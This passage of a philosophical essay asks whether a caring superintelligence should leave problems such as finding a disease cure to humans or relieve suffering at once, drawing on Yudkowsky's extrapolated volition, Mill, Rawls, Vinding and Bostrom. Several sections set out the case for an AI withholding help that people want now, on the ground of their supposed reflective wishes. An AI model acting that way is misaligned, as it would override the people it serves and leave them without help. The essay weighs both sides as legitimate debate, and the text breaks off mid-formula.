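# Would people, on full reflection, want challenges left to them or want help at once?

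## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of thinking. Most writers on the subject worry that such systems might not care about people at all. A smaller debate is about a superintelligence that does care and could solve most of the problems people have. Some writers argue that it should still leave many of those problems to people, because people would want this if they knew more and thought longer. Critics reply that not everyone shares a few thinkers' taste for challenge, and that people in pain would have to wait for help. Other critics doubt that striving is so important to a good life.

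One case shows most of the disagreement. A superintelligence can provide a cure for a fatal disease today. Without its help, human researchers would find the same cure in thirty years. In this case, the cure works, is free and has no side effects, so the only question is whether to give it now. Four people have something at stake.

- A patient will die of the disease in five years. If the machine waits for the researchers, she dies twenty-five years before they succeed.
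- A researcher has given his working life to the disease. Thirty years will probably outlast his career, so he stands to lose his part in the work more than the moment of discovery.
- A labourer is healthy and wants shorter hours. The cure does little for him, but a machine that can cure diseases could probably do much of his job too, and a general policy of leaving problems to people would leave him with his.
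- A contemplative wants quiet. She has no problem that she wants solved and no wish for a harder one.

The argument for holding back rests on what the four would want after learning and thinking a good deal more, not on the quick answers they would give if asked now.

### Decision and volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explained the idea with two boxes, exactly one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was. A helper who knows where it is and gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Fred will be disappointed and wish he had chosen differently.

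People often make this kind of inference. In a later reference entry, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. Most of us would bring the lemonade, guessing that the friend would ask for it if they knew what was in the refrigerator.

In the box example, Yudkowsky lists several things a helper might do for Fred: advise him to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him make his own mistake so that he takes more care next time. Knowing that Fred wants the diamond is not enough to decide among these, because he might also want to find it himself. Similarly, the patient and the researcher in the cure case both want the disease gone, but they disagree about how and how soon.

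### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), applies this idea to everyone at once. He proposed that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up farther together, where those wishes agree. Extrapolation means finding out what a person would want given these four improvements.

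If Fred knew more, he would choose box B instead of box A. Thinking faster also includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a way that takes three ropes and a teddy bear. Being more the people we wished we were is harder. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The last operation is growing up farther together. Yudkowsky includes it because people change one another's minds, and he does not want to consult the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell.

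Each operation could change what the four people in the cure case want, and the direction is not obvious. If the researcher became more the person he wished he were, he might find that some of his attachment to the problem was a desire for credit, or he might just as easily find that the attachment was the best thing about him. With more thought, the labourer might want better work rather than less work, or he might want to stop working altogether. The definition itself favours neither effort nor ease. Much may depend on which improvements one makes to a person and in what order. Philosophers know this difficulty from ideal-adviser theories, which hold that what is good for you is what an improved version of you would want for you as you are.

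Yudkowsky used the terms spread, muddle and distance for different ways that extrapolated wishes can be unclear or in conflict. He called these terms ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

| Measure | Meaning | Example from Yudkowsky | In the cure case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | A 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute | The researcher may grieve for his project for years or take up another within a month |
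| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | Not wanting the banana on getting it, and complaining on not getting it | The labourer resents his work and is wretched without it |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now | Far-future selves who prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow | The patient would agree at once that she wants the cure; that she wants people to find it unaided would take a lot of explaining |
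| Coherence | Strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, without strong opposition | A weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might not prevail against a strong, clear one of 10% | Nearly everyone may want the disease gone and still disagree over who should end it |

The last column only illustrates the terms. Nobody knows what these people would want after so much reflection.

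Yudkowsky sets different limits for machines and for people on how far to extrapolate someone's wishes. He writes that a human helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are too unreliable at it and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should accept that. A writer who holds that dying patients would, on full reflection, prefer to leave medicine to the doctors is going well beyond this limit. The writer may fairly reply that this is a guess about what a far better extrapolator would find, and not a licence to overrule anyone, but the guess still extrapolates a long way from the patients' present wishes.

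CEV is supposed to do little where people's wishes do not cohere. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a page on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate takes place, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the machine should act only on the coherent parts and elsewhere keep acceptable options open. His later entry gives the example of people who agree that they do not want a runaway AI to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings. The machine should prevent the destruction and not interfere with the choice of toppings.

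Yudkowsky did not claim to know what CEV would produce, and he discouraged others from speculating. Members of one mailing list had to donate ten dollars to his institute to argue about it for 48 hours. His own guess was that people would want CEV to apply "emergency first aid" to civilization but not to do humanity's work for it. The cure is hard to classify in these terms, because it is first aid to the patient but humanity's work to the researcher.

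He has since become much more cautious about building such a thing. The later entry recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI, meaning make its goals match the ones they intend, and even then only for a second AI, not the first. In a signed note from 2023, he adds that attempting it at all was probably not a good move for present-day humans, even with a long time to deliberate. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, calls CEV "far out of reach for our first try at AGI", meaning an AI with general human-level ability or better.

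These doubts concern engineering, and people still use CEV to pose questions. In April 2026 the LessWrong writer Habryka asked in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* what an autocrat would do with the world if he could become wiser, learn any fact and stop worrying about keeping power. Habryka is fairly hopeful but grants that people might diverge radically from one another as they reflect. If they do, there may be no single answer to what people would want on full reflection, about challenges or much else.

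### Restraint, relief, challenge and rest

Four more words need definitions because ordinary usage blurs their meanings. Restraint is a helper's deliberate choice to leave people a problem that it could solve. A machine that fails to provide a cure because it cannot find one is not showing restraint. Relief is the removal of suffering or deprivation by whatever means works soonest. A challenge is a demanding task whose outcome depends on a person's own effort and skill. Rest is calm, leisure or contentment that a person values for itself and not as recovery for more work.

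Challenge and suffering often occur together, but neither requires the other. The patient suffers, but her illness is not a challenge in this sense, because nothing she does will change how it ends. The researcher has a challenge and may be enjoying it enormously. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, an early piece, Yudkowsky uses solving a complex new problem as his basic example of fun. More recent defenders of restraint also deny that they want anyone to suffer. The Slow Panic's *The Solved World* argues against letting a superintelligence steer people toward the best available outcomes. It argues for preserving uncertainty about, for example, whether a relationship will last or a risky career move will succeed, and holds that this is compatible with a great deal of comfort and security.

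So an argument for keeping challenge is not yet an argument for keeping disease. The cure case is hard because the researcher has his problem only for as long as the patient has her disease. One could try to separate the two by having the machine treat every patient without revealing the biology, so that the researcher could go on looking for an explanation. Some researchers would surely still care about a problem whose solution was already saving lives, but others would feel that somebody had reduced their life's work to a pastime.

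Rest also differs from relief. Relief removes something bad and ends once that thing is gone, whereas rest can go on indefinitely. The cured patient may go straight back to a sixty-hour week, which is relief without rest. The contemplative is not in distress, so she needs no relief and wants the quiet to continue. The labourer's case is ambiguous. If he is exhausted, the first hours cut from his working week are relief. Beyond that he may want rest, or he may want time to build a boat, which would replace a challenge his employer chose with one of his own.

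People in the researcher's position already ask for something like restraint. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released over 700 files with solutions to prominent problems in mathematics. The next day AHM (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics, objected that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" and called for a science centred on human understanding. A month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), had warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can prompt enough AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its potential. That same month Howlett (2026) reported that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had declared a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field.

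These are serious people asking a machine's owners to hold back, but they have more than one reason. The association also objects to how OpenAI treats the norms of research, and Tao worries partly that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas. Hardly anyone dies because a problem in pure mathematics goes unsolved, so the episode is decent evidence that some experts want to keep their problems, but very weak evidence of what they would want if the problem were a disease.

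### Three questions in one

The question whether people would, on full reflection, want challenges left to them runs three others together:

- Is the wish for challenge widely shared, or does it belong mainly to a certain kind of person?
- Does reflection strengthen the wish?
- Does the wish outweigh relief where the two conflict?

Answering yes to any one of these questions leaves the others open. If nearly everybody wants challenge now, they might still lose that wish on reflection, for instance if they discovered that they had mostly wanted admiration. Or few might want it now but more might come to want it on reflection, as when the labourer finds, after a year of short hours, that he misses being good at something. In neither case do we learn whether the patient should wait. The researcher may love his problem, and love it more the longer he thinks about it, but still want the cure at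 once because he entered the field to help people who were dying. Yudkowsky takes largely this view in *Free to Optimize*, an essay that otherwise defends people's wish to steer their own lives. He writes that if he were trying to cure cancer, he would not care whether he or the AI cured it.

The three questions also call for different evidence. A survey can show how many people say they want demanding work, but not what they would say after reflection that nobody has carried out. Evidence for that has to come from how people change as they learn more, grow older or get what they thought they wanted. How to weigh challenge against relief is partly a moral question, which facts about the strength of people's wishes cannot settle alone. The researcher's wish concerns his own life, but granting it would harm the patient. The argument that longer reflection would change her mind also helps her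 little. CEV would model her reflection without waiting for it, but if she has to reflect herself, she has only five years to do it unless she gets the cure.

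## The case that reflection would favor leaving challenges to people

It is easy to see why the patient wants the cure. It takes more argument to show why the researcher's wish to keep his problem should count for anything, and the best version of that argument has four premises:

1. People want some outcomes to depend on their own choices, as well as wanting the outcomes to be good.
2. Help from a far stronger agent cuts that dependence, or takes away the pressure to use one's own strength.
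3. People who understood this would want such help limited.
4. The wish is strong enough and common enough to count in deciding what a superintelligence should do.

Most of the material for the first two premises comes from Yudkowsky's series of essays on what he called fun theory. LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, a short reference entry, defines this as the study of how to design for fun in a future society. The other two premises need other support, some of which philosophers offered long before anyone worried about superintelligence.

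### Steering one's own life

The first premise is about real control, not just the feeling of it. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky wants to steer his own life and not merely believe that he does, just as someone in love wants a real person rather than a puppet they mistake for one. The philosopher Toby Ord asked in the comments whether two lives with identical brain states could contain different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky replied that they could, because by "fun" he means what makes a life go well, which depends partly on whether your lover is real. Readers who think only experiences matter will reject this premise, because on their view a loss of control that nobody ever notices doesn't make anyone's life worse.

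If people want real control, a helper cannot solve the problem by saying it will not rescue anyone, so that they keep trying, and then rescuing them anyway. Yudkowsky remarks that this trick didn't work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who both headed the US central bank. A superintelligence could probably lie better, but people who want to steer their own lives would not want it to lie to them.

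Games give the premise some everyday support. In a companion essay, Yudkowsky imagines a future in which machines do all the work and people play computer games. Programs help with the hard parts, and then designers make the games themselves easier, until the player is staring at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". Hardly anyone would want that game, although it delivers the victory sooner. *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his advice to people who write about utopias, recommends clearing away drudgery to make room for better challenges instead of getting rid of work. But players choose their games, lower the difficulty when they get stuck and lose very little when they fail. Their behaviour shows that people like challenges they have picked and can quit, but a defender of restraint needs to show more than that.

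### The $250 and the million

Help from another human rarely threatens this kind of control. According to Yudkowsky, this is because a human helper cannot steer every part of your future that you could have steered yourself, so some of it is left to you. A much stronger helper could leave you nothing to steer, and his money example shows how it might do so with a very small gift.

Suppose an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000 and knows you well enough to predict that you will earn $999,750 if left alone. It gives you $250 and goes away, and you earn the rest. Yudkowsky has two speakers argue over how much of this was your doing. One gives you credit for 99.975% of the money because you earned that share. The other replies that if you had decided to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that too and given you the whole million, so you would have ended up with the same amount.

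Now suppose the AI gives you $1,000,000 regardless of what it expects you to do, and you earn your $999,750 on top. Call this the flat gift and the other policy the top-up.

| Policy | You work | You do nothing | Difference your work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $999,750 | $0 | $999,750 |
| Top-up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Flat gift of $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

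If you earn *e*, the top-up pays 1,000,000 − *e*, so you finish with a million for any *e* up to that amount. The flat gift pays 1,000,000 regardless, so you finish with 1,000,000 + *e*. The flat gift is four thousand times as large as the $250, but every dollar you earn still adds a dollar to what you have. In this sense, a larger gift may constrain a life less. Welfare systems face a similar choice. A benefit that shrinks by a dollar for each dollar earned leaves people no better off for working, and an unconditional payment avoids this. One reader of the essay made a related comparison, preferring fixed rules for government help to an official deciding case by case what would be good for the claimant.

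The speaker who gave you the credit replies that once the AI has handed over the $250 and left, you would have only $250 if you did nothing, so surely the million depends on your work. When imagining you idle, this speaker holds the gift fixed, while the other holds the AI's policy fixed. Yudkowsky's speaker defends the second approach by appealing to Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone and leave an open box containing a thousand dollars. People who take only the closed box treat the predictor's action as depending on their choice, even though the predictor acted first. If they are right, the AI's gift depends on your choice too.

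Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's Problem, so it would be better if the second premise didn't rest on it. Arguably it doesn't have to, because the AI could wait until the end of the year and make up whatever you were short. Your idleness would then cause the larger payment in the ordinary way, and your work would still make no difference to the total.

The speakers then discuss a stranger case, in which the AI gives you the million outright, but only because it has calculated that you will then finish with exactly $1,999,750, its target. You receive the same money and do the same work as under the flat gift, yet the speaker who dislikes the top-up objects again, because the AI has still settled the total in advance. His opponent finds this alarming, since a helper would have to worry about how it reached its decision as well as what it did. One commenter stated the wish more neatly, saying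 that what matters is what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. Another added that the difference in outcomes should be in proportion to the difference in your actions. Put this way, the wish seems much less odd, because people judge friends and employers partly by what they would have done in other circumstances.

A different commenter thought that the top-up takes away less than Yudkowsky supposes. You end up with the same amount of money whether you get rich mostly by your own effort or in idleness, but these are very different lives, and you still choose between them. That seems right, and it narrows the second premise to the claim that the top-up removes your influence over how much money you have.

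The flat gift preserves the effect of your work but weakens your motive to do it. Someone who already has a million dollars has less reason to earn the next $999,750 than someone who has $250. Yudkowsky also worries that people who believe in strong help stop using their own strength. He gives the example of parents who put a hundred million dollars in a trust fund and whose children never become strong, though he adds that this depends partly on genes and that not every overhelped child turns out this way.

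The example of a flat gift of money also doesn't apply to curing a disease. An AI can give you a million dollars and still leave you to earn more, but a disease can be cured only once. Whoever cures it first takes away everyone else's chance to do so. Yudkowsky also exempts cancer from his argument, so the money example is a better guide to careers and fortunes than to medicine.

People may also lose something just by living alongside much more capable minds. Iain M. Banks's novels describe the Culture, a rich and peaceful society in which superintelligences called Minds run almost everything. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky complains that the Culture's humans have elaborate games but little to do that has lasting consequences, and that the Minds don't need them, although they need to feel needed. He asks whether readers would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without the Minds.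 Many people might, but an imaginary critic in his essay objects that the wealth depends on the Minds. One commenter argued that the humans do need the Minds, which protect them from people who would seize power.

### What informed people choose

The third premise needs some reason to think that people in general, not just one writer, come to favour demanding activity as they learn more. John Stuart Mill offered one in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he proposed to rank pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. He held that one pleasure is higher in quality than another if nearly everyone who knows both prefers it, even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other. He thought these competent judges clearly prefer a way of life that uses their higher faculties. Few people, he wrote, would agree to become one of the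 lower animals in return for all the pleasures an animal can have.

Many people who know both kinds of pleasure choose the easier one, which is a difficulty for Mill. He answers that they have lost the capacity for the other kind, often for lack of time or opportunity, and so are no longer competent to judge. This is plausible for a labourer who comes home too tired to read. But if Mill says it about everyone who chooses ease, no evidence can count against him. The remaining judges may also favour what they have trained themselves to enjoy. Someone who has played the violin for ten years has a better ear, but also a reason to believe that the ten years were well spent. People who tried the violin for a year and gladly gave it up are not counted as judges. A defender of Mill can fairly reply that judges need training to know what a hard activity is like, but that training may still bias them.

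A person can also use her higher faculties without facing a challenge. Mill counts pleasures of feeling and imagination among the higher pleasures, and a contemplative person could enjoy those all day without attempting anything she might fail at. In the same chapter, he names tranquillity and excitement as the main constituents of a satisfied life and says that either is often enough by itself.

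In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) comes closer to the idea of full reflection. On his account, your good is the plan of life you would choose if you knew all the relevant facts and had carefully considered the consequences. Principles of rational choice narrow the options to a set of plans, none better than the others, and you decide among them. He expects people with different abilities and circumstances to find happiness in different things.

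Rawls adds a claim about motivation that he calls the Aristotelian Principle. Other things equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and they enjoy it more as those abilities develop or the activity becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and draughts well will generally prefer chess. If this is true, informed people will tend to plan demanding lives.

The Aristotelian Principle describes only a tendency, and Rawls allows that other inclinations can override it. He imagines a man whose one pleasure is counting blades of grass, although he earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems. Most of us would look for some explanation, such as a neurosis. But if this is the life the man would really choose, then his good centres on counting grass. His informed choice determines what is good for him, and the principle only predicts how most people would choose. A superintelligence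 that withheld help from him to develop his mathematics would be acting against his good.

The Aristotelian Principle is also not enough by itself to show that a superintelligence should leave people real problems. Chess satisfies the principle, and so would a lifetime of harder and harder games in a world without disease. The case for restraint needs Yudkowsky's complaint that games lack lasting consequences, which the principle does not support.

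Rawls's less famous principle of postponement, one of the book's principles of rational choice, supports restraint more directly. Under this principle, if you are unsure which of several things you will want later, you should keep them all open, other things equal. A machine that holds back a proof can still publish it next year, but once it publishes, it cannot give mathematicians their unsolved problem back. This is a good reason to wait until people know what they want, provided nothing urgent depends on the answer. It gives the patient no reason to wait, because she will die in the meantime.

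### Why difficulty might be good in itself

Mill and Rawls both argue from what people enjoy or prefer. The philosopher Gwen Bradford, in *Achievement* (2015), explains why difficulty might be valuable even when nobody enjoys it. She defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently brings about some result, and difficulty as a matter of how much effort the person has to put in. Effort exercises the will, and she thinks exercising the will, like exercising reason, is part of human excellence. A hard climb can therefore be valuable even if reaching the top serves no useful purpose. If she is right, informed people have a reason to want challenges whether or not they like them.

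But her account may not require a superintelligence to hold back much. If a task's difficulty depends on the effort it takes from the person doing it, the task stays difficult for that person even when a machine could do it in a second. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for many years, and becoming a grandmaster still takes enormous work. By the same reasoning, the researcher could still achieve something difficult after the machine had cured the patients, though he would not be the person who saved them.

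If effort adds value, her account may also imply that people should carry pianos upstairs when there is a lift. A defender can answer that effort is only one good among several, and that people could spend the same effort on something better. That answer is sensible, but it also supports a great deal of help, since a machine that moves the piano frees someone to practise on it.

### Would people want the help limited?

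In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky says he thinks turning down available help often won't preserve a challenge, because a way around the challenge makes it feel less real even to people who diligently refuse it. A climber who could press a button and appear at the summit may not feel that she is doing what earlier climbers did. If that is right, the researcher cannot protect his problem just by ignoring the machine. The machine must not offer him the answer. It probably must not offer it to anyone else either, since he would hear about it, and his wish would then be about other people's lives as well as his own.

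In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, another LessWrong writer, Alicorn (2012), replies that withholding help creates artificial difficulty. If an AI could get her out of trouble and chose not to, she would resent it as she resented busywork at school. She plans to try making butter one day, but is glad she doesn't have to whenever she wants scrambled eggs. She adds that people would know the missing help was somebody's fault, because somebody would have built the AI to withhold it.

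Yudkowsky and Alicorn could both be right, since people differ. Some would find a problem spoiled if the answer were available, and others if a machine withheld it. In that case, restraint cannot give people back the experience of facing a hard problem that nobody can solve for them, and one group will be disappointed whether the machine offers answers or withholds them.

Yudkowsky's own proposal tries to avoid this. In *Free to Optimize* he points out that people don't pray to gravity to ignore their aeroplanes, because they know gravity doesn't adapt to individuals. They learn how it works and use it. The best help might similarly be better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and exploit, with nobody managing individual lives. He got the idea from the legal doctrine that courts should follow precedent, which makes the law predictable enough for people to plan around.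 He had made a similar proposal in 2004 for a small set of background rules, and gave ageing as an example of a present rule he would like to replace.

Better rules could relieve a lot of suffering without taking decisions away from anyone, so they are probably the most attractive form of restraint. One commenter doubted that the rules could be simple. The improvements people want involve complicated human concepts, and a rule that applied them might need to be intelligent itself, which would bring back the meddling. Another replied that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. Alicorn could still complain that somebody chose these rules and could have chosen easier ones. Vladimir_Nesov told her that Yudkowsky meant his laws to help people notice what is wrong with proposed utopias, not for an AI to enforce, and that an AI would need some way of working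 out what the rules should be. If that way is extrapolation, the choice of rules again depends on what people would want on reflection.

Reflection could weaken the wish for control. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* observed that most agents able to steer our ancestors were selfish, so people who did not resist would have ended up working for someone else's benefit. Someone who learned this might question whether to resist a helper who really is benevolent. But she might keep resisting, just as parents still love their children after learning why parental love evolved. LessWrong's entry on fun theory gives bloodlust as a value people might wish to lose and suggests keeping curiosity and the love of learning. People might plausibly either keep or lose their dislike of being steered.

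### How much would the wish count?

These essays contain little evidence that the wish is common. Yudkowsky mentions a claim that organisms prefer rewarding themselves to receiving rewards from a caretaker, but he could not trace it properly and warns that it may be bogus. In a conversation that Alicorn posted under her essay, a friend called SarahC says the worst thing in many people's lives is knowing they are not good at much. That fits the first premise but doesn't show that such people want less help. They might want a very good teacher, and a superintelligence could presumably be one.

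The 2004 paper's rules for combining people's wishes would give restraint some advantage. Yudkowsky wanted the system to be conservative about saying yes and to listen carefully for no, so that preventing something would take less agreement than bringing about a specific future. If a request to leave problems alone counts as a no, a determined minority might get its way. But it is unclear what counts as a no in the cure case. Withholding the cure could be a refusal to interfere, or it could be the choice of a particular future in which the patient dies, and her wish not to die is also a strong and clear no. Before he finished the paper, Yudkowsky also stopped treating these rules as a settled part of the procedure for finding out what people want, and came to see them as features of a world that people might choose to live in.

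Everyone can also share a wish without caring about it very much. LessWrong's entry lists challenge alongside pleasure, love, social interaction and learning as things a fulfilled life needs, and calls maximising any one of them alone a common mistake. Someone could accept the first three premises and still give up a good deal of challenge for more time with the people they love.

A commenter named Richard asked whether Yudkowsky would reject coherent extrapolated volition if it turned out not to want fun at all, or resign himself to a future with much less fun than it could have had. Yudkowsky takes a fairly strict position on such questions in the 2004 paper, writing that anyone who would tamper with the procedure to make it come out right may as well abandon it. He would let the builders switch the machine off before its final, irrevocable step, but not steer it towards the answer they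 had hoped for.

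## The case that reflection would favor fast help for people who suffer

Suppose a superintelligence could cure a disease but left the cure for human researchers to find, and a patient died waiting. The researchers would have the satisfaction of finding it, and people who fell ill later could use it, but she would gain nothing. Advocates of fast help think that anyone who properly understood her position, including the researchers, would want her to have the cure now.

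This view combines two claims. The first is the ethical claim that severe suffering gives other people a reason to relieve it, and that this reason outweighs most of what they would otherwise like to do. The second is that people would accept this more firmly the more they knew and thought. The view's supporters have written a great deal about the first claim but rather little about the second.

### A direct appeal for help

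The philosopher Karl Popper made the ethical claim in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. In the passage, which *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* reprints, he writes that suffering makes "a direct moral appeal" for help, and that there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. The patient's suffering makes such an appeal, while the researcher, who reasonably wants his work to stay interesting, is already doing well.

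The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld argues in *Suffering and moral responsibility* (1999) that suffering is objectively bad and that we are therefore obliged to prevent it. According to a review with the same title, he defends only a prima facie duty, which weightier considerations can override, and he denies that only happiness and suffering matter. On his view, challenge could matter too, but it would justify making the patient wait only if it mattered more than her illness.

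Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, goes further and ranks the reduction of extreme suffering above every other aim. He imagines walking past a house where someone is in torment that we could end at no risk to ourselves. He thinks we would find it very hard, standing outside that house, to call anything else more important. A superintelligence that has a cure and withholds it is likewise leaving a great many people in torment that it could end.

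Vinding challenges a possible defense of restraint, that the disease is killing the patient and the machine is only leaving things alone. Few people would accept a hundred dollars if doing so caused a stranger an hour of torture. Refusing to give up a hundred dollars to prevent that hour seems much less bad, even though in both cases you end up a hundred dollars richer and the stranger suffers the same. He attributes the difference to omission bias, a tendency to judge harm that we allow more leniently than harm that we cause. The researcher would never infect the patient to give himself an interesting problem, so he needs to explain why he may let her stay ill for the same reason. Many philosophers think that harming really is worse than failing to help, but they mostly find it hard to excuse a failure to help when helping requires very little sacrifice.

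Even if the researchers' gains add up to more than the patient loses, they may not make up for her loss. Vinding gives the example of two children who must either both ride a roller coaster or both stay off. One would love the ride and the other would find it very unpleasant. If both would be perfectly fine without it, he thinks it is common sense to keep them off, probably even if many more children would love the ride. He also cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's compensation principle, on which a benefit to someone who is already well off cannot make up for another person's burden. Parfit allowed an exception for people we love. If the researcher were the patient's son, his success might be some compensation to her, but most patients are not related to the researchers.

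The researcher can suffer too. Vinding defines suffering as an overall bad feeling, which excludes a frustrating afternoon of absorbing work but could easily include the researcher's grief over losing his life's work. Still, he can recover from that grief and perhaps find another problem, while the patient needs the cure to recover from her disease.

This argument applies less easily to death than to pain. Popper's asymmetry concerns suffering, but if the disease killed painlessly and without warning, the patient would lose decades of life and might hardly suffer at all. Most deaths do bring suffering or prevent people from doing things they badly wanted to do. But the objection to letting her die early also depends on the ordinary belief that losing a life worth living is bad, however it happens.

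Vinding's history gives some support to the claim about reflection. He used to believe that happiness and suffering matter equally, and he dismissed arguments like his present ones, mainly because he avoided thinking about how bad suffering can get. He describes changing his mind as a long process that he resisted, and he did not want the answer he reached. But he is one person, and many others have thought hard about the same arguments without changing their minds. Popper doubted that rational argument could settle the matter.

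In *A convergence of moral motivations*, Vinding gives a reason to expect more agreement than that. A compassionate person cares about intense suffering because she attends to the sufferer. Someone who mainly cares about consistency may reason that intense suffering is worth avoiding for him and therefore for everyone. Both want intense suffering avoided, though for different reasons, and this matters for CEV because it acts only where many people's wishes agree. Either might want this more strongly if reflection gave them vivid knowledge of what such pain is like. Vinding acknowledges that the consistent person can avoid extending his concern to everyone if he finds a relevant difference between his own pain and other people's.

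### The cancer exception

Yudkowsky, the main author on restraint, concedes much of this. In the argument about the million dollars in *Free to Optimize*, the speaker he writes as most opposed to outside help says he would not care whether he or the AI cured cancer. This speaker explains that people sometimes care only about what works and sometimes also care about the journey. He does care how he gets rich, because earning the money is part of what he calls the eudaimonic journey, after the Greek word for a life that goes well.

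Yudkowsky does not give a rule for telling such cases apart. A plausible one is to ask who is harmed if the person fails. If I fail to earn a million dollars, I have less money, but if I fail to cure cancer, other people die. We admire a climber who turns down a helicopter ride to the summit, but we would be horrified by a mountain rescuer who turned one down to keep the rescue challenging. Under this rule, people would keep the challenge in careers, games, art and most of mathematics, but would get help at once with medicine and famine relief.

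The 2004 paper also supports fast help. Yudkowsky guesses that the more obvious a need is, the more likely people's extrapolated wishes are to converge at medium distance, meaning on things they would accept after a good deal of education and argument. He thinks this convergence might be enough for "emergency first aid" even if a machine could model people only roughly. He adds that a real CEV should "shut up and help" without arguing with anyone.

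If he is right, a machine could establish the patient's wish for the cure with far less extrapolation than any wish to wait, and so with fewer chances of error. That gives relief a practical advantage over restraint. But this is a guess, and it applies more clearly to her disease than to everything else a superintelligence could improve.

### What a year of waiting costs

One rough measure of the delay is how many people die each year while it lasts. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives 63 million deaths for 2025, using United Nations data. For 2026, *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, reproduces the medium projection from the UN's 2024 revision, which is 8.3 billion people and 7.7 deaths per thousand, or about 64 million deaths.

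If *D* is the number of deaths in a year, *s* the share of them that the withheld help would prevent, and *T* the years of restraint, then restraint costs *D* × *s* × *T* lives. With *D* at 64 million:

| Share of deaths the help would prevent | Lives lost per day | Lives lost in one year | Lives lost in thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,750 | 640,000 | 19.2 million |
| 10% | about 17,500 | 6.4 million | 192 million |
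| 50% | about 88,000 | 32 million | 960 million |

The shares are assumptions, since nobody knows what a superintelligence could cure or how quickly the cures would reach people. The thirty-year column fits the cure case, where nothing works until the researchers succeed. With many diseases, people would find some cures along the way, and if they closed the gap at a steady pace, the total would be about half that column's figure. But the UN expects yearly deaths to rise for decades, which would push the total up.

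Counting deaths is also a crude measure. A man of ninety whom the machine saves from one disease may die of another within two years, while a child may gain seventy years. Both count equally in the table, which leaves out everyone whose illness hurts but does not kill. Even so, if the help would prevent only one death in a hundred, as in the top row, a defender of restraint has to justify more than half a million preventable deaths for a single year's restraint.

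### The dragon and the operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about the harm caused by delay for more than twenty years. *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2002) tells of a dragon that eats people, eventually a hundred thousand every day. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims on time. When scientists propose a missile to kill the dragon, the king's adviser on morality objects that a finite life is a blessing and that killing the dragon would undermine human dignity. A small boy says he wants his granny back, and the public takes his side. Twelve years later the missile works, and the king, in tears, asks why they started so late.

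The dragon stands for ageing. In the moral that follows the story, Bostrom estimates that ageing kills about seventy people a minute, so a one-year delay in finding a cure would lead to more deaths than Canada has people. He says he took the adviser's phrases mostly word for word from real opponents of life extension.

Unlike the adviser, who wants the dragon to live, a defender of restraint may want it dead but want people to kill it themselves. In Bostrom's story they do, working round the clock while the king sleeps on the factory floor, and the story can be read as praise for a great challenge. But suppose a stranger had brought a finished missile to the first meeting. If people had turned it down so that they could build their own, about 438 million of them would have died over the twelve years, and it is hard to imagine the king explaining that to the boy.

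The fable also includes a delay that seems reasonable. The missile is ready a week before the planned launch, and firing it at once would save 700,000 people. The king orders another round of checks, because a miss would set the project back four years. At a hundred thousand deaths a day, a four-year setback would mean about 146 million deaths, so the week's delay saves lives overall if the checks cut the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point. A delay to preserve a challenge would need a justification other than saving more lives.

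Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. About 170,000 people die every day, he writes, so developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Launching gives people now alive a longer expected life, adjusted for quality, if

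*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

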